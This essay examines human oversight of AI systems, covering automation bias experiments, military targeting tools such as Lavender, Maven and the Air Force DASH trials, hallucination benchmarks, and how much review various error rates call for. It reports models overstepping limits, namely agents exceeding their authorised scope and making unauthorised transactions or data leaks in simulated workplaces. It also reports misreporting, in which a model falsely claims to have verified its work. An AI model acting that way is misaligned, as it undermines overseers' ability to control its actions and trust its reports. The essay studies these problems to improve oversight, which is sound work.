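*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the same test, run in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compares them with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had also been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. The researchers estimate that cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

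Both figures are far below the 65% in Skitka's simulator. Differences between the tasks may explain much of the gap. The cadets had committed to an answer before they heard the advice and had nothing else to do, while Skitka's students were steering with a joystick when the wrong instruction arrived.

It is also unclear why the cadets did better than the public. In practice rounds with two possible answers, the public was right 52% of the time, close to chance, and the cadets 77%, so the public had more reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the cadets were volunteers, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. Kahn and colleagues think military training may be responsible but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

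The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. I think this tells us little about how often people turned down a correction they needed, though a rate that high would be a serious problem for any army that relies on good software. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524 easier trials with such advice. The paper counts 516, so it seems to have included trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who kept a right answer in those trials would have counted as rejecting correct advice.

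People sometimes reject correct information from machines. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

### When two are worse than one

A supervisor can make a system worse as well as better. The best evidence on the net effect is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but slightly worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, such as spotting a fake review. Combinations tended to do better in tasks where people created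 something, such as a text or an image.

Adding the AI also tended to help when people were better at the task, but adding people tended to hurt when the AI was better, presumably because they could not tell when to overrule it. Green's objection to oversight rules is based on the same difficulty.

*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how F-18s launch from aircraft carriers. During a catapult launch, the computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and the navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the stick because correcting the computer makes a crash more likely. The pilot still watches the launch and remains responsible for the aircraft.

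The meta-analysis compares average performance, and an average can hide the rare errors that matter most. Even where the AI performs better than the human, a supervisor who lowers accuracy slightly but prevents most disasters may be worth having.

### Checking text and approving an agent

In the experiments with aircraft and gauges, the machine gave one short answer and the person had something to compare it with. A language model may produce three pages, and the reviewer has to find the doubtful sentence before judging it. Hallsworth thinks the style of the text makes this harder, because a language model can qualify its claims and explain its reasoning, so it seems to have checked its own work and the reviewer relaxes. He argues this but does not measure how many errors reviewers miss.

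He distinguishes two problems that call for nearly opposite remedies, though one person can have both on the same day. Some reviewers have too much to read. In a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers that he cites, those who did a lot of AI oversight had 12% more mental fatigue. Other reviewers have too little to do, because the AI is nearly always right and they only sign off. Their attention drifts, and they slowly lose the skill needed to notice a mistake.

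Software developers were among the first large groups of people to supervise AI. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. In 2026 Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of these requests. Most are probably harmless, so this figure, like the caseworkers' 2%, doesn't show how carefully people check them.

Anthropic also found that new users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with hundreds of sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They were moving from approving actions in advance (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (on the loop). This may be a sensible use of their attention, but the figures don't measure whether they caught more of the agent's mistakes that way.

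### Lavender and the twenty seconds

The Israeli army has used software called Lavender in Gaza to search large databases for suspected fighters. In April 2024 the magazine +972 quoted unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked before authorising a bombing, mostly checking that the person was a man.

The Israeli army denied this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify people as militants, that its systems are only tools for analysts, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that the claim about reviews lasting seconds was "likely incorrect", and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

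These accounts conflict about the time, but reviews could have been hasty even if the explanation in the footnote is correct. Commanders can accept a fairly weak match, and officers can then spend very little time on each one because nobody expects them to ask for more. Without records of how long reviewers spent on each file and what they opened, outsiders cannot settle the matter.

If the 20-second figure is right, the check could have caught only one conspicuous kind of mistake. An officer who listens to a few seconds of a recording can notice that the software has marked a woman, but not that a man's phone used to belong to someone else, or that a man who shares a fighter's name is the fighter's cousin. Studying the same summary for longer would not have helped much, because the reviewer would have had to open other sources to find those errors.

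If the footnote is right, longer reviews might not have changed much for a different reason: a reviewer who applies a rule faithfully does not catch errors that the rule allows. Suppose commanders accept any match that is at least 80% likely to be correct. A careful officer can confirm that every match meets this standard, and up to one in five of the people on the list may still be the wrong person.

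### A thousand targets in a day

The review time per target matters more as the number of targets grows. One person reviewing 1,000 targets would need under 6 hours at 20 seconds each, but 500 hours at 30 minutes each.

The United States said it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day of its campaign against Iran in 2026. According to Kahn and colleagues, American commanders reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. Information that used to take hours or days to reach senior commanders reached them in minutes through the system.

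We cannot tell from the number of strikes how anyone reviewed them. Staff may have studied many of the targets for months before the war, since an air base or a missile factory does not move. A single target may also have received several strikes or reviews. Targets that appeared during the fighting, such as mobile launchers, would be the difficult cases, and we do not know from the total how many of the thousand were of that kind.

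Staff numbers give a rough idea of how much time people have to check each target. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, a US Army unit using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If those 20 people each spent a 12-hour shift only reviewing targets, and there were 1,000 targets, they would have about 14 minutes for each. But they also have other work, and if reviewing took up a quarter of their time, each target would get less than 4 minutes. The 2,000 people in the older cell would have had a hundred times as long.

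An army could use the labour it saves on finding targets to check them more thoroughly. If software does the searching and 200 people do the checking, the army needs only a tenth of its old staff, and each target can get more than two hours of checking. But armies buy these systems largely to move faster, so a commander who gains a day may prefer to use it to strike more targets.

### The arithmetic of review

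Even a reviewer with plenty of time approves some wrong recommendations and rejects some correct ones. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer stops 30 of the 50, which is far better than most of Skitka's students did, but also rejects 5% of the 950 correct recommendations, or about 48. The result is 20 wrongful strikes and 48 missed targets, or 68 wrong outcomes, compared with 50 without a reviewer.

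A simple count of errors therefore makes the reviewer look harmful. But a wrongful strike may kill a family, while a missed target may only mean that an enemy truck survives until next week. Let H be the cost of a wrongful strike and M the cost of missing a correct target. Without review the cost is 50H. With review it is 20H + 47.5M. Review is worthwhile, leaving aside the reviewer's time, if

30H > 47.5M, or H > 1.6M.

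If a wrongful strike is ten times as bad as a missed target, the reviewer reduces the total harm from the equivalent of 500 missed targets to about 248. Most people would consider a wrongful strike on a house much more than ten times as bad.

In air defence, failing to shoot down a missile can do more harm than shooting the wrong target. Suppose the system recommends shooting at 1,000 incoming objects, 50 of which are friendly aircraft, and a missile that gets through does ten times as much harm as shooting down a friendly aircraft. If each friendly aircraft shot down counts as one unit of harm, the same reviewer raises the total from 50 to 495, because he lets 48 real missiles through. People can reasonably want him to review strikes on houses but not missile defence, even though his judgement is equally good in both.

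The case for review also changes as the machine improves. In the table, the reviewer stops 60% of errors and rejects 5% of correct recommendations, however accurate the machine is.

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Errors the reviewer stops | Correct ones he rejects | Wrong outcomes with review | Review pays if a wrongful strike is worse than a missed target by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
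| 200 | 120 | 40 | 120 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 30 | 48 | 68 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 6 | 50 | 54 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 50 | 50 | 83 |

When a machine makes many mistakes, human review reduces the total number of errors, even if rejecting a valid target counts the same as approving a mistaken one. If the machine errs only once in 1,000 recommendations, the reviewer rejects 83 valid targets for each mistaken one stopped. Review could still be right for strikes on homes, but only if a mistaken strike is judged far more harmful than a missed valid target.

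Review also takes more time per error caught as the machine's errors become rarer. At 30 minutes per target, catching one error takes about 17 hours when 50 in 1,000 recommendations are wrong and over 800 hours when one is. The reviewer is also unlikely to stay as good as the table assumes, because a person who has seen 900 correct recommendations in a row expects the next one to be correct. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

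An army can avoid much of the loss from mistaken rejections by having a second officer review them, though only for targets that can wait. In the example with 50 errors, the first reviewer rejects about 78 targets, so the second officer has 78 files to study instead of 1,000 and can take an hour over each. Suppose she decides four in five of them correctly. She restores 38 of the 48 good targets and mistakenly restores 6 of the 30 bad ones. That leaves 26 wrongful strikes and about 10 missed targets, or 36 wrong outcomes, compared with 50 for the machine alone.

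### What helps people notice

Skitka tested several obvious remedies in a second simulator experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. One group was told, as usual, that they could check the aid's recommendations, and another was told that they must. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared beside each instruction on the screen. Neither the order to check, the label, nor a second crew member produced a significant improvement.

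Teaching students what automation bias errors are and how to avoid them made them less likely to follow wrong instructions. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six (43%), compared with 3.84 in the group with the usual training. The lesson didn't reduce the other kind of error, and trained students overlooked as many unannounced events as everyone else.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong suggestions from software made radiologists of every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that organisations are too quick to respond to apparent over-reliance on machines with training and new procedures, which do not address all its causes. The Tornado's destruction supports this argument, because better-trained soldiers would still have lacked the codes and the radio links.

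The failure of the second crew member bears on the EU's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match. Skitka's pairs watched the same display together, and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve, so each could assume the other was watching. The EU rule requires separate confirmation, which may work better. If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 16% of errors get past both. If they rely on the same misleading summary, they may miss the same errors, and the share that gets past both could stay close to 40%.

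Making people accountable has had mixed results. When Mosier and colleagues told some pilots they would have to answer for their performance, it made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may make pilots careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel responsible. If the second explanation is right, threatening reviewers with punishment will achieve little.

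The display may matter more than the warnings. Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. She told them how reliable each source was and varied the figures. The students showed no overall preference for the computer and generally followed whichever source was more reliable. People in the simulator had probably followed bad instructions because they did not look at the gauges, not because they disbelieved them. A reviewer's screen should therefore show the evidence against a recommendation beside it. However, a written scenario is much calmer than a cockpit, and someone has to find the contrary evidence before the screen can show it.

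Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs make people think critically about an output and verify it independently. Simple explanations of the machine's reasoning can make misplaced trust more likely. Reviewers can keep some independence by recording their own judgement before they see the machine's, as the cadets did. The cadets' low error rate is encouraging, but the experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it does not show that the order made the difference. An independent judgement also takes about as long as doing the work without the machine, which few organisations will accept for every case.

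Hallsworth suggests limiting how many AI systems one person supervises, setting aside working hours without oversight duties, and having people regularly practise the task the AI has taken over. These are reasonable responses to fatigue and fading skills, but he presents them as ideas to try, and the survey behind the first two measured how tired people felt, not what they overlooked.

After the loss of the Tornado, the British relied less on vigilance. The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its transponder with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warning work for every type of transponder failure. The inquiry also thought that the Patriot's criteria for a hostile missile should have been much narrower. Measures like these reduce the number of mistakes that reach the person with a minute to decide, whatever that person's state of mind.

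An organisation needs to measure the results of whatever it tries. It can mix known errors in with the real cases and count how many the reviewers catch, as airports do when they add images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. It should also add known correct cases and count how many the reviewers reject. It can then use the measured rates in place of the 60% and 5% assumed in the arithmetic above. The two counts would also show whether a reviewer who has 20 seconds for each case does better than no reviewer.

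## How often current generative models err, and what supervision their errors call for

Published error rates for generative models range from under 1% to 91%. Much of the spread comes from the tests, which differ in what counts as an error and in whether the questions are everyday or obscure. How closely a person needs to check a model's output depends on the error rate for the task and on whether the person would notice an error by looking.

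### Why models state falsehoods

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, traces such answers to two stages of training.

In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model learns which strings of words are likely. It rarely misspells words because spelling follows patterns that recur constantly, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If the date appears only once in the training text, perhaps in an obituary, or not at all, the model has very little information about it. The model has still learned that a question about a birthday is usually followed by a date, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

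Kalai and colleagues express this as an inequality. Suppose someone uses the model's probabilities to sort an even mixture of true and false statements. The model's own rate of false statements is then at least

2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − V/E − δ,

where V/E is the number of valid answers relative to the number of possible errors, which is tiny for birthdays, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. A forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on 70% of the days for which she predicts a 70% chance of rain. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, so a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will also state false ones. The paper's rule of thumb is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the text contains no mistakes.

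Other errors have a simpler cause. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly said "DEEPSEEK" has two or three Ds, when it has one, partly because such models process text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem before answering, spells the word out and counts correctly. Better models can therefore eliminate some kinds of error, but better reasoning won't supply facts missing from the training text, such as a person's birthday.

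In the second stage, *post-training*, companies refine the model, often to reduce its errors. They also want it to do well on standard tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. On those nine, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, and "I don't know" scores nothing. Human preferences also encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, and that models overestimate how likely they are to be right.

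Kalai and colleagues want test-makers to state a confidence target, t, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, answering is worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model with an 80% chance of being right would lose a point on average by answering and should decline.

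Khlaaf, who opposes any use of these models for targeting, calls hallucination an "inherent property" of them. A 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues, which *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises, supports her in one sense by showing that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program which looked up answers in a database, did sums on a calculator and otherwise printed "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The two claims are compatible because Xu and colleagues count any departure from the right answer as a failure, while Kalai and colleagues do not count a refusal as an error. The practical issue is how many questions a model can decline and still be worth using.

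### What the tests of late 2026 measure

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that penalises wrong guesses on difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The company Artificial Analysis runs it on new models and publishes three figures. *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The *net score* is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, including those it declined.

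In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as of 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the best accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46. We can use these figures to estimate what each model does with 1,000 such questions, to within about ten either way.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or only partly right | Share wrong among right and wrong answers |
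|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 586 | 46 | 368 | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 680 | 220 | 100 | 24% |

Fable answers more questions correctly, but it also gives nearly five times as many false answers. Its hallucination rate is about 69%, because it gives false answers to 220 of the 320 questions it does not answer correctly, although it is wrong on only 22% of all the questions. People often misread this rate as the share of all answers that are false. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports a rate of 91% for an earlier Google model, which means that the model nearly always guessed when it did not have the answer.

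A very low rate can be just as misleading. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in November, 4%, but it did not have one of the top three net scores, which implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. In September, Artificial Analysis listed a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, at 1%, presumably because it declined to answer nearly every question.

The leading models have improved quickly. In November 2025, only four of 40 models had more right answers than wrong ones, and the best net score was 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best score in Artificial Analysis' results was 33 in April 2026 and 44 in September. The October version dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with these. But a new model is not always more reliable than the one it replaces. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model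 with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), this model declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did and gives more right answers and more wrong ones, leaving its net score about the same.

All these questions are hard by design. By contrast, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, an older model, on thousands of prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT conversations and had an AI grader with web access check the answers. Aigazine, a news site, reports that about 0.8% of the claims were wrong and 5.8% of the responses contained at least one major error. The true rates may be higher, because an AI grader can miss errors.

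The hallucination test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in normal use.

Google DeepMind (2025) combined four kinds of factual test, covering recall, web search, faithfulness to a supplied document, and questions about images. The best of 15 models scored 68.8% overall in December 2025, and scores were generally lowest on images. Those models are nearly a year old, but weakness on images matters for armed forces, which collect much of their intelligence as pictures and video.

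### Khlaaf's figure of 50%

Khlaaf writes that generative AI fabricates outputs "often at a rate of 50% accuracy", but she names no test. The figure was fair, or even generous, for difficult questions answered from memory in November 2025, when 36 of the 40 models tested gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. It is too low for the leading models of late 2026. When they answer the same kind of question rather than declining, Fable 5.1 is right about 76% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon about 93%. In ordinary conversation, the share of false claims was near 1% even for an older model.

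A model with 50% accuracy also does not necessarily make false statements half the time. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 59% of the questions correctly, and it declined or only partly answered most of the rest.

Her argument is stronger without the number. She also argues that these models do badly on tasks unlike anything in their training data, and that war constantly produces such tasks. Kalai and colleagues also list unfamiliar prompts among the causes of error. An enemy who hides launchers in bakery vans is deliberately creating situations that no training set contains. None of the tests above measures performance under those conditions, so a model's scores on them cannot show that it is fit for targeting or that it is wrong half the time.

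### What the Air Force found

In 2025, the US Air Force compared people and machines in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second trial, six companies and an Air Force team had two weeks to build software that matched a target with an aircraft and a weapon. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the results as described by Major General Robert Claude, whose team led the series. The software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the human crews produced three in 16 minutes. That is about 0.8 seconds per plan against 320, which matches the "about 400 times faster" that Breaking Defense reported.

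Some of the machine's plans would not have worked. Claude gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor assigned to a target under cloud. He expected to need a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to confirm that plans were viable. The official release, Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, is more favourable. It reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

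Both accounts can be true if the human crews also produced many bad plans, and the third trial suggests that they did. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force article by Henley, reports that people took about 19 minutes to draw up courses of action, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The software took under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's courses of action met the same standard. The organisers watched for hallucinations and observed none. Breaking Defense (2026) concluded that at least one algorithm had made fewer errors than the humans.

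This result favors the machines and weakens the assumption that planning by hand is safer. But 97% was the winning team's score among seven teams, and the article omits the other scores, the number of plans, and how many of the tools were language models. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. The trial may therefore not have tested for the mistake Claude had described.

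The Air Force also scored only whether a plan would work. A plan can be viable and tactically valid even if the building it destroys is a school. In the second trial, the crews received targets that someone had already identified, so the results do not show whether software can identify targets correctly. The results support using AI to plan an attack on a known target much more than using it to decide who or what is a target.

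Planning also tolerates errors unusually well, because a commander carries out only one plan per problem. In the second trial, two companies each generated more than 6,000 plans for about 20 problems in an hour, about 300 per problem. Checking 6,000 plans at a minute each would take 100 hours, but an officer need only examine a few for each problem. If 70% are valid and she picks five at random, the chance that all five are bad is about 0.2%. If the software instead produced a list of 6,000 suspects, she would have to check every entry, because each bad one could lead to a strike on the wrong person.

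### The gap between 50% and 80% reliability

METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. For an 80% success rate, it was 27 minutes.

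A manager who saw only the first figure might give the model half a day's work and find that it failed half the time. That is acceptable for some work, such as coding, where a programmer can run automatic tests on the result and try again if it fails, but an officer cannot retry an air strike.

Even 80% reliability is far below what anyone would accept for a dangerous task. METR fits an S-shaped curve to its results, and we can roughly extend that curve from the two published points. At 95% reliability, the model would manage tasks that take a person about two minutes, and at 99%, tasks that take about seven seconds. Both estimates lie well beyond the published points, and small changes in the curve would change them a good deal. Newer models can handle longer tasks, but a longer 50% horizon does not by itself show how often a model succeeds at short ones.

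### How errors build up over many steps

Long tasks fail more often partly because they have more steps that can go wrong. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, a system that gets each step right with probability r completes n steps without an error with probability rⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

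A system that is 99% reliable at each step makes at least one error in about four out of ten 50-step tasks. To reduce that to one task in a hundred, each step would have to fail only about once in 5,000 tries. The GPT-5.2 results show a similar pattern. If 0.8% of claims are wrong, a response with seven or eight independent claims will contain a false one about 6% of the time, close to the 5.8% of responses in which OpenAI found a major error.

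Military systems often pass the output of one algorithm to another. In AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf describes different types of algorithm "chained together", each with its own flaws. For example, one program transcribes a call, a second translates it, a third links the voice to a name and a fourth ranks the name by threat. If the first gets a street name wrong, the rest can work perfectly and still lead to the wrong house. The mistake is hard for an officer to spot because they see a name and a score but not the call.

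The formula is too pessimistic for systems that find and fix their own mistakes, as reasoning models sometimes do. A check after each step that catches 80% of errors would also lower the error rate per step from 1% to 0.2% and raise the chance of 50 clean steps from 61% to 90%. A single check at the end that catches 80% of failed tasks would leave about 8% of tasks wrong, compared with 10% when every step is checked. But 80% is probably unrealistic for the final check, because a misheard street name is much harder to find in a finished report than in a transcript.

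Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, also exceeded the scope that people had authorised in several incidents in 2026.

### Which errors a reviewer can see

A reviewer can catch an error only if something available to them contradicts it. The reviewers' own failings come on top of this.

| Error | What would expose it | Can a reviewer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| A report cites a court case that does not exist | A search of court records | Yes, within minutes |
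| A plan assigns an infrared weapon to a target under cloud | A weather report and knowledge of the weapon | Yes, if the reviewer is an expert |
| A translation reverses the meaning of a message | The original, and someone who reads the language | Yes, with both |
| A report states that the model ran a check that it never ran | A log of what the software did | Only from the log |
| A summary omits the one message that contradicts it | All the messages | Only by redoing most of the work |
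| A caption describes irrigation pipes as rocket tubes | Sharper images or a second source | Often not |

False citations have the worst reputation because they have embarrassed lawyers in court, but they are among the easiest errors to catch. Each one refers to a specific public record, so a clerk who knows nothing about the case can look it up.

Some errors are hard to catch even when someone checks the source. Suppose a model's caption for a drone video reads "two men loading long tubes into a van." An officer who reads only the caption has no reason to doubt it, because it is clear and plausible. If she opens the video, she may see two men, a van and something long, which fits the caption. At that distance the camera may not have recorded the detail that separates a pipe from a rocket tube, so studying the video longer won't help. She needs another source, such as a lower pass by the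 drone or someone who knows that the field they are in belongs to a farmer.

An officer can also introduce an error herself, for example by asking a model where the enemy's command post is in a district that has none. hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for its Mythos Preview model, reports an 80% honesty rate on questions with false premises. In the other 20% of cases, the model did not properly challenge the premise. The officer is unlikely to notice such a failure, because the answer agrees with what she already believed. *The System Hallucination Scale* suggests that training may be a cause, because the people who rate answers prefer those that agree with them.

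Models' false reports about their own work deserve separate attention because reviewers often rely on such reports to decide what to check. In coding tasks that OpenAI chose to provoke false reports, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented what it had done four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The false claims included statements that the results had been verified. A reviewer who believes such a statement will skip the part that most needs checking. Companies can avoid this fairly cheaply by having separate software log what the model does.

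### Close supervision, narrower use, automatic checks and abstention

The example of the invented benefits agency shows roughly how much supervision a given error rate calls for. The agency did best by checking every recommendation when between about 1.7% and 10% were wrong, skipping the checks when fewer were wrong, and dropping the model when more were. If the published error rates held for the agency's work, it would not need to routinely check single everyday claims (0.8% wrong). It would need to check full responses (5.8% with a major error) and Gemini 4 Carbon's answers to hard questions (7% wrong), and it would do better without Fable 5.1's answers to hard questions (24% wrong). The agency could therefore need all three arrangements in one office, depending on what people asked the software to do. Its real error rates could be quite different, so it would have to measure them on its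 own cases.

*Close supervision* is enough when a competent person can check the output against independent evidence in much less time than doing the work would take. Translations, footage searches, and weapon plans for known targets usually qualify. To check a weapon plan, the reviewer still needs the weather report and enough experience to remember that infrared sensors cannot see through thick cloud.

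Supervising an agent also depends on the agent stopping to ask. OpenAI tested whether models do this in simulated workplaces, where the instructions were deliberately ambiguous but every task could be completed safely. It ran each model with and without a written policy on when to get the user's approval, such as before a purchase.

| Share of tasks with a harmful or unauthorised outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
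|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, overall | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, overall | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, data leaks | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut the older model's failures by more than half, but it reduced Astra's much less and had no measurable effect on data leaks. One explanation is that in the remaining failures, Astra did not treat the action as one that needed approval. If so, a person who waits for the agent to ask would never hear about them, so separate software has to enforce the approval rule by blocking the action.

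*Automatic checks* are enough when a program can test the output against a definite rule or record. Software can confirm that a cited case exists, that a column of figures adds up, or that no plan pairs an infrared weapon with a cloudy forecast, and it can check 6,000 plans as carefully as six. But these checks cover only what someone thought to specify. Claude said the Air Force's two-week sprint left too little time to "build in the checks and balances".

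A second language model can check more cases, but it is less dependable. Kalai and colleagues note that language-model graders sometimes accept a confident wrong answer as correct. Two models trained on similar text may also share gaps in what they learned. If neither was trained on overhead views of farm irrigation equipment and the first mistakes it for rocket tubes, the second may well confirm the mistake.

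*Abstention* means the model declines to answer when it is unsure and passes the question to a person. It works best for questions of fact, where models produce some measurable signal of their own uncertainty. In a multilingual test of Mythos Preview, 12.1% of the answers were wrong and 55.2% were "unsure", according to hugobowne's summary. Kalai and colleagues cite work from 2022 showing that a model's answers and internal activity both contain signals of whether it is right. But post-training can weaken the link between confidence and accuracy. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after post-training.

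How useful it is for a model to decline to answer depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses k points. On the 1,000 hard questions above, Fable 5.1 scores 680 − 220k and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 586 − 46k, so Carbon, the more cautious model, does better whenever k is greater than about 0.54. If k is 9, Fable scores −1,300 and Carbon scores 172. Fable might decline more often if its instructions stated the penalty, as Kalai and colleagues propose. But Carbon's caution leaves people to deal with 368 questions that it did not fully answer.

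Letting a model decline to answer when it is unsure does not help when it is confidently wrong. A model that mistakes pipes for rocket tubes may assign the wrong description a high probability. Declining is also a poor option when an answer is urgent, such as when an air-defence crew has ten seconds left.

*Narrower use* means not using the model for certain tasks. It is the right choice when the errors are serious, reviewers cannot see them, no automatic rule can catch them and the model gives no warning. Judging from intercepted calls and blurred video that a particular man is a fighter meets all four conditions. An officer can check the translation of each call but has no record against which to check the inference that connects the calls to the man. If that inference is wrong, the man may die before anyone finds out. Staff can still use the model to find and translate the calls, provided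 that people draw the conclusion from the originals.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes further, calling for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI of any kind until states have agreed on rules and guarantees. The evidence above supports a moratorium on using AI to decide who is a target, because no published test shows acceptable error rates at that task. It gives less support for extending the moratorium to the choice of weapon once people have identified the target. In the Air Force's third trial, more than half of the plans that people drew up by themselves were not viable, and a weapon that suits neither the target nor the weather may hit someone else.

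## How many years human oversight should last

An *end condition* is the date, test result or decision at which a requirement for human oversight ends. Few laws or proposals contain one, and most people who name a year are predicting what machines will be able to do by then. Hardly anyone has proposed and justified a specific number of years for which people should approve a weapon's attacks or a benefits agency's decisions.

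A government could require oversight for a fixed number of years, until the machine passes a test, for a term that someone has to renew, or permanently. These rules differ most when officials forget about them or cannot agree on what to do next.

| Rule | Example | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight for a fixed number of years | A House bill's five-year duty to check targets against a second source | The check ends |
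| Oversight until the machine passes a test | A ban on unsupervised weapons that independent testers have not certified | People stay |
| A requirement for oversight that needs renewing | The 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons | The requirement ends |
| A permission to do without oversight that needs renewing | One-year waivers in a Senate bill | People come back |
| Oversight for good | Human control over nuclear launch | People stay |

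If a requirement for human oversight must be renewed periodically, a distracted legislature ends the oversight by accident. The same inattention restores oversight if the law instead requires renewing the permission to operate without it.

### Dates that people have named

The latest date, 2047, comes from the US Air Force's 2009 *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, which described how the service's drones might develop up to that year. The plan predicted that by then technology would cut the time needed to observe a situation and act on it to microseconds or less. People would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring decisions, instead of "in the loop", making them.

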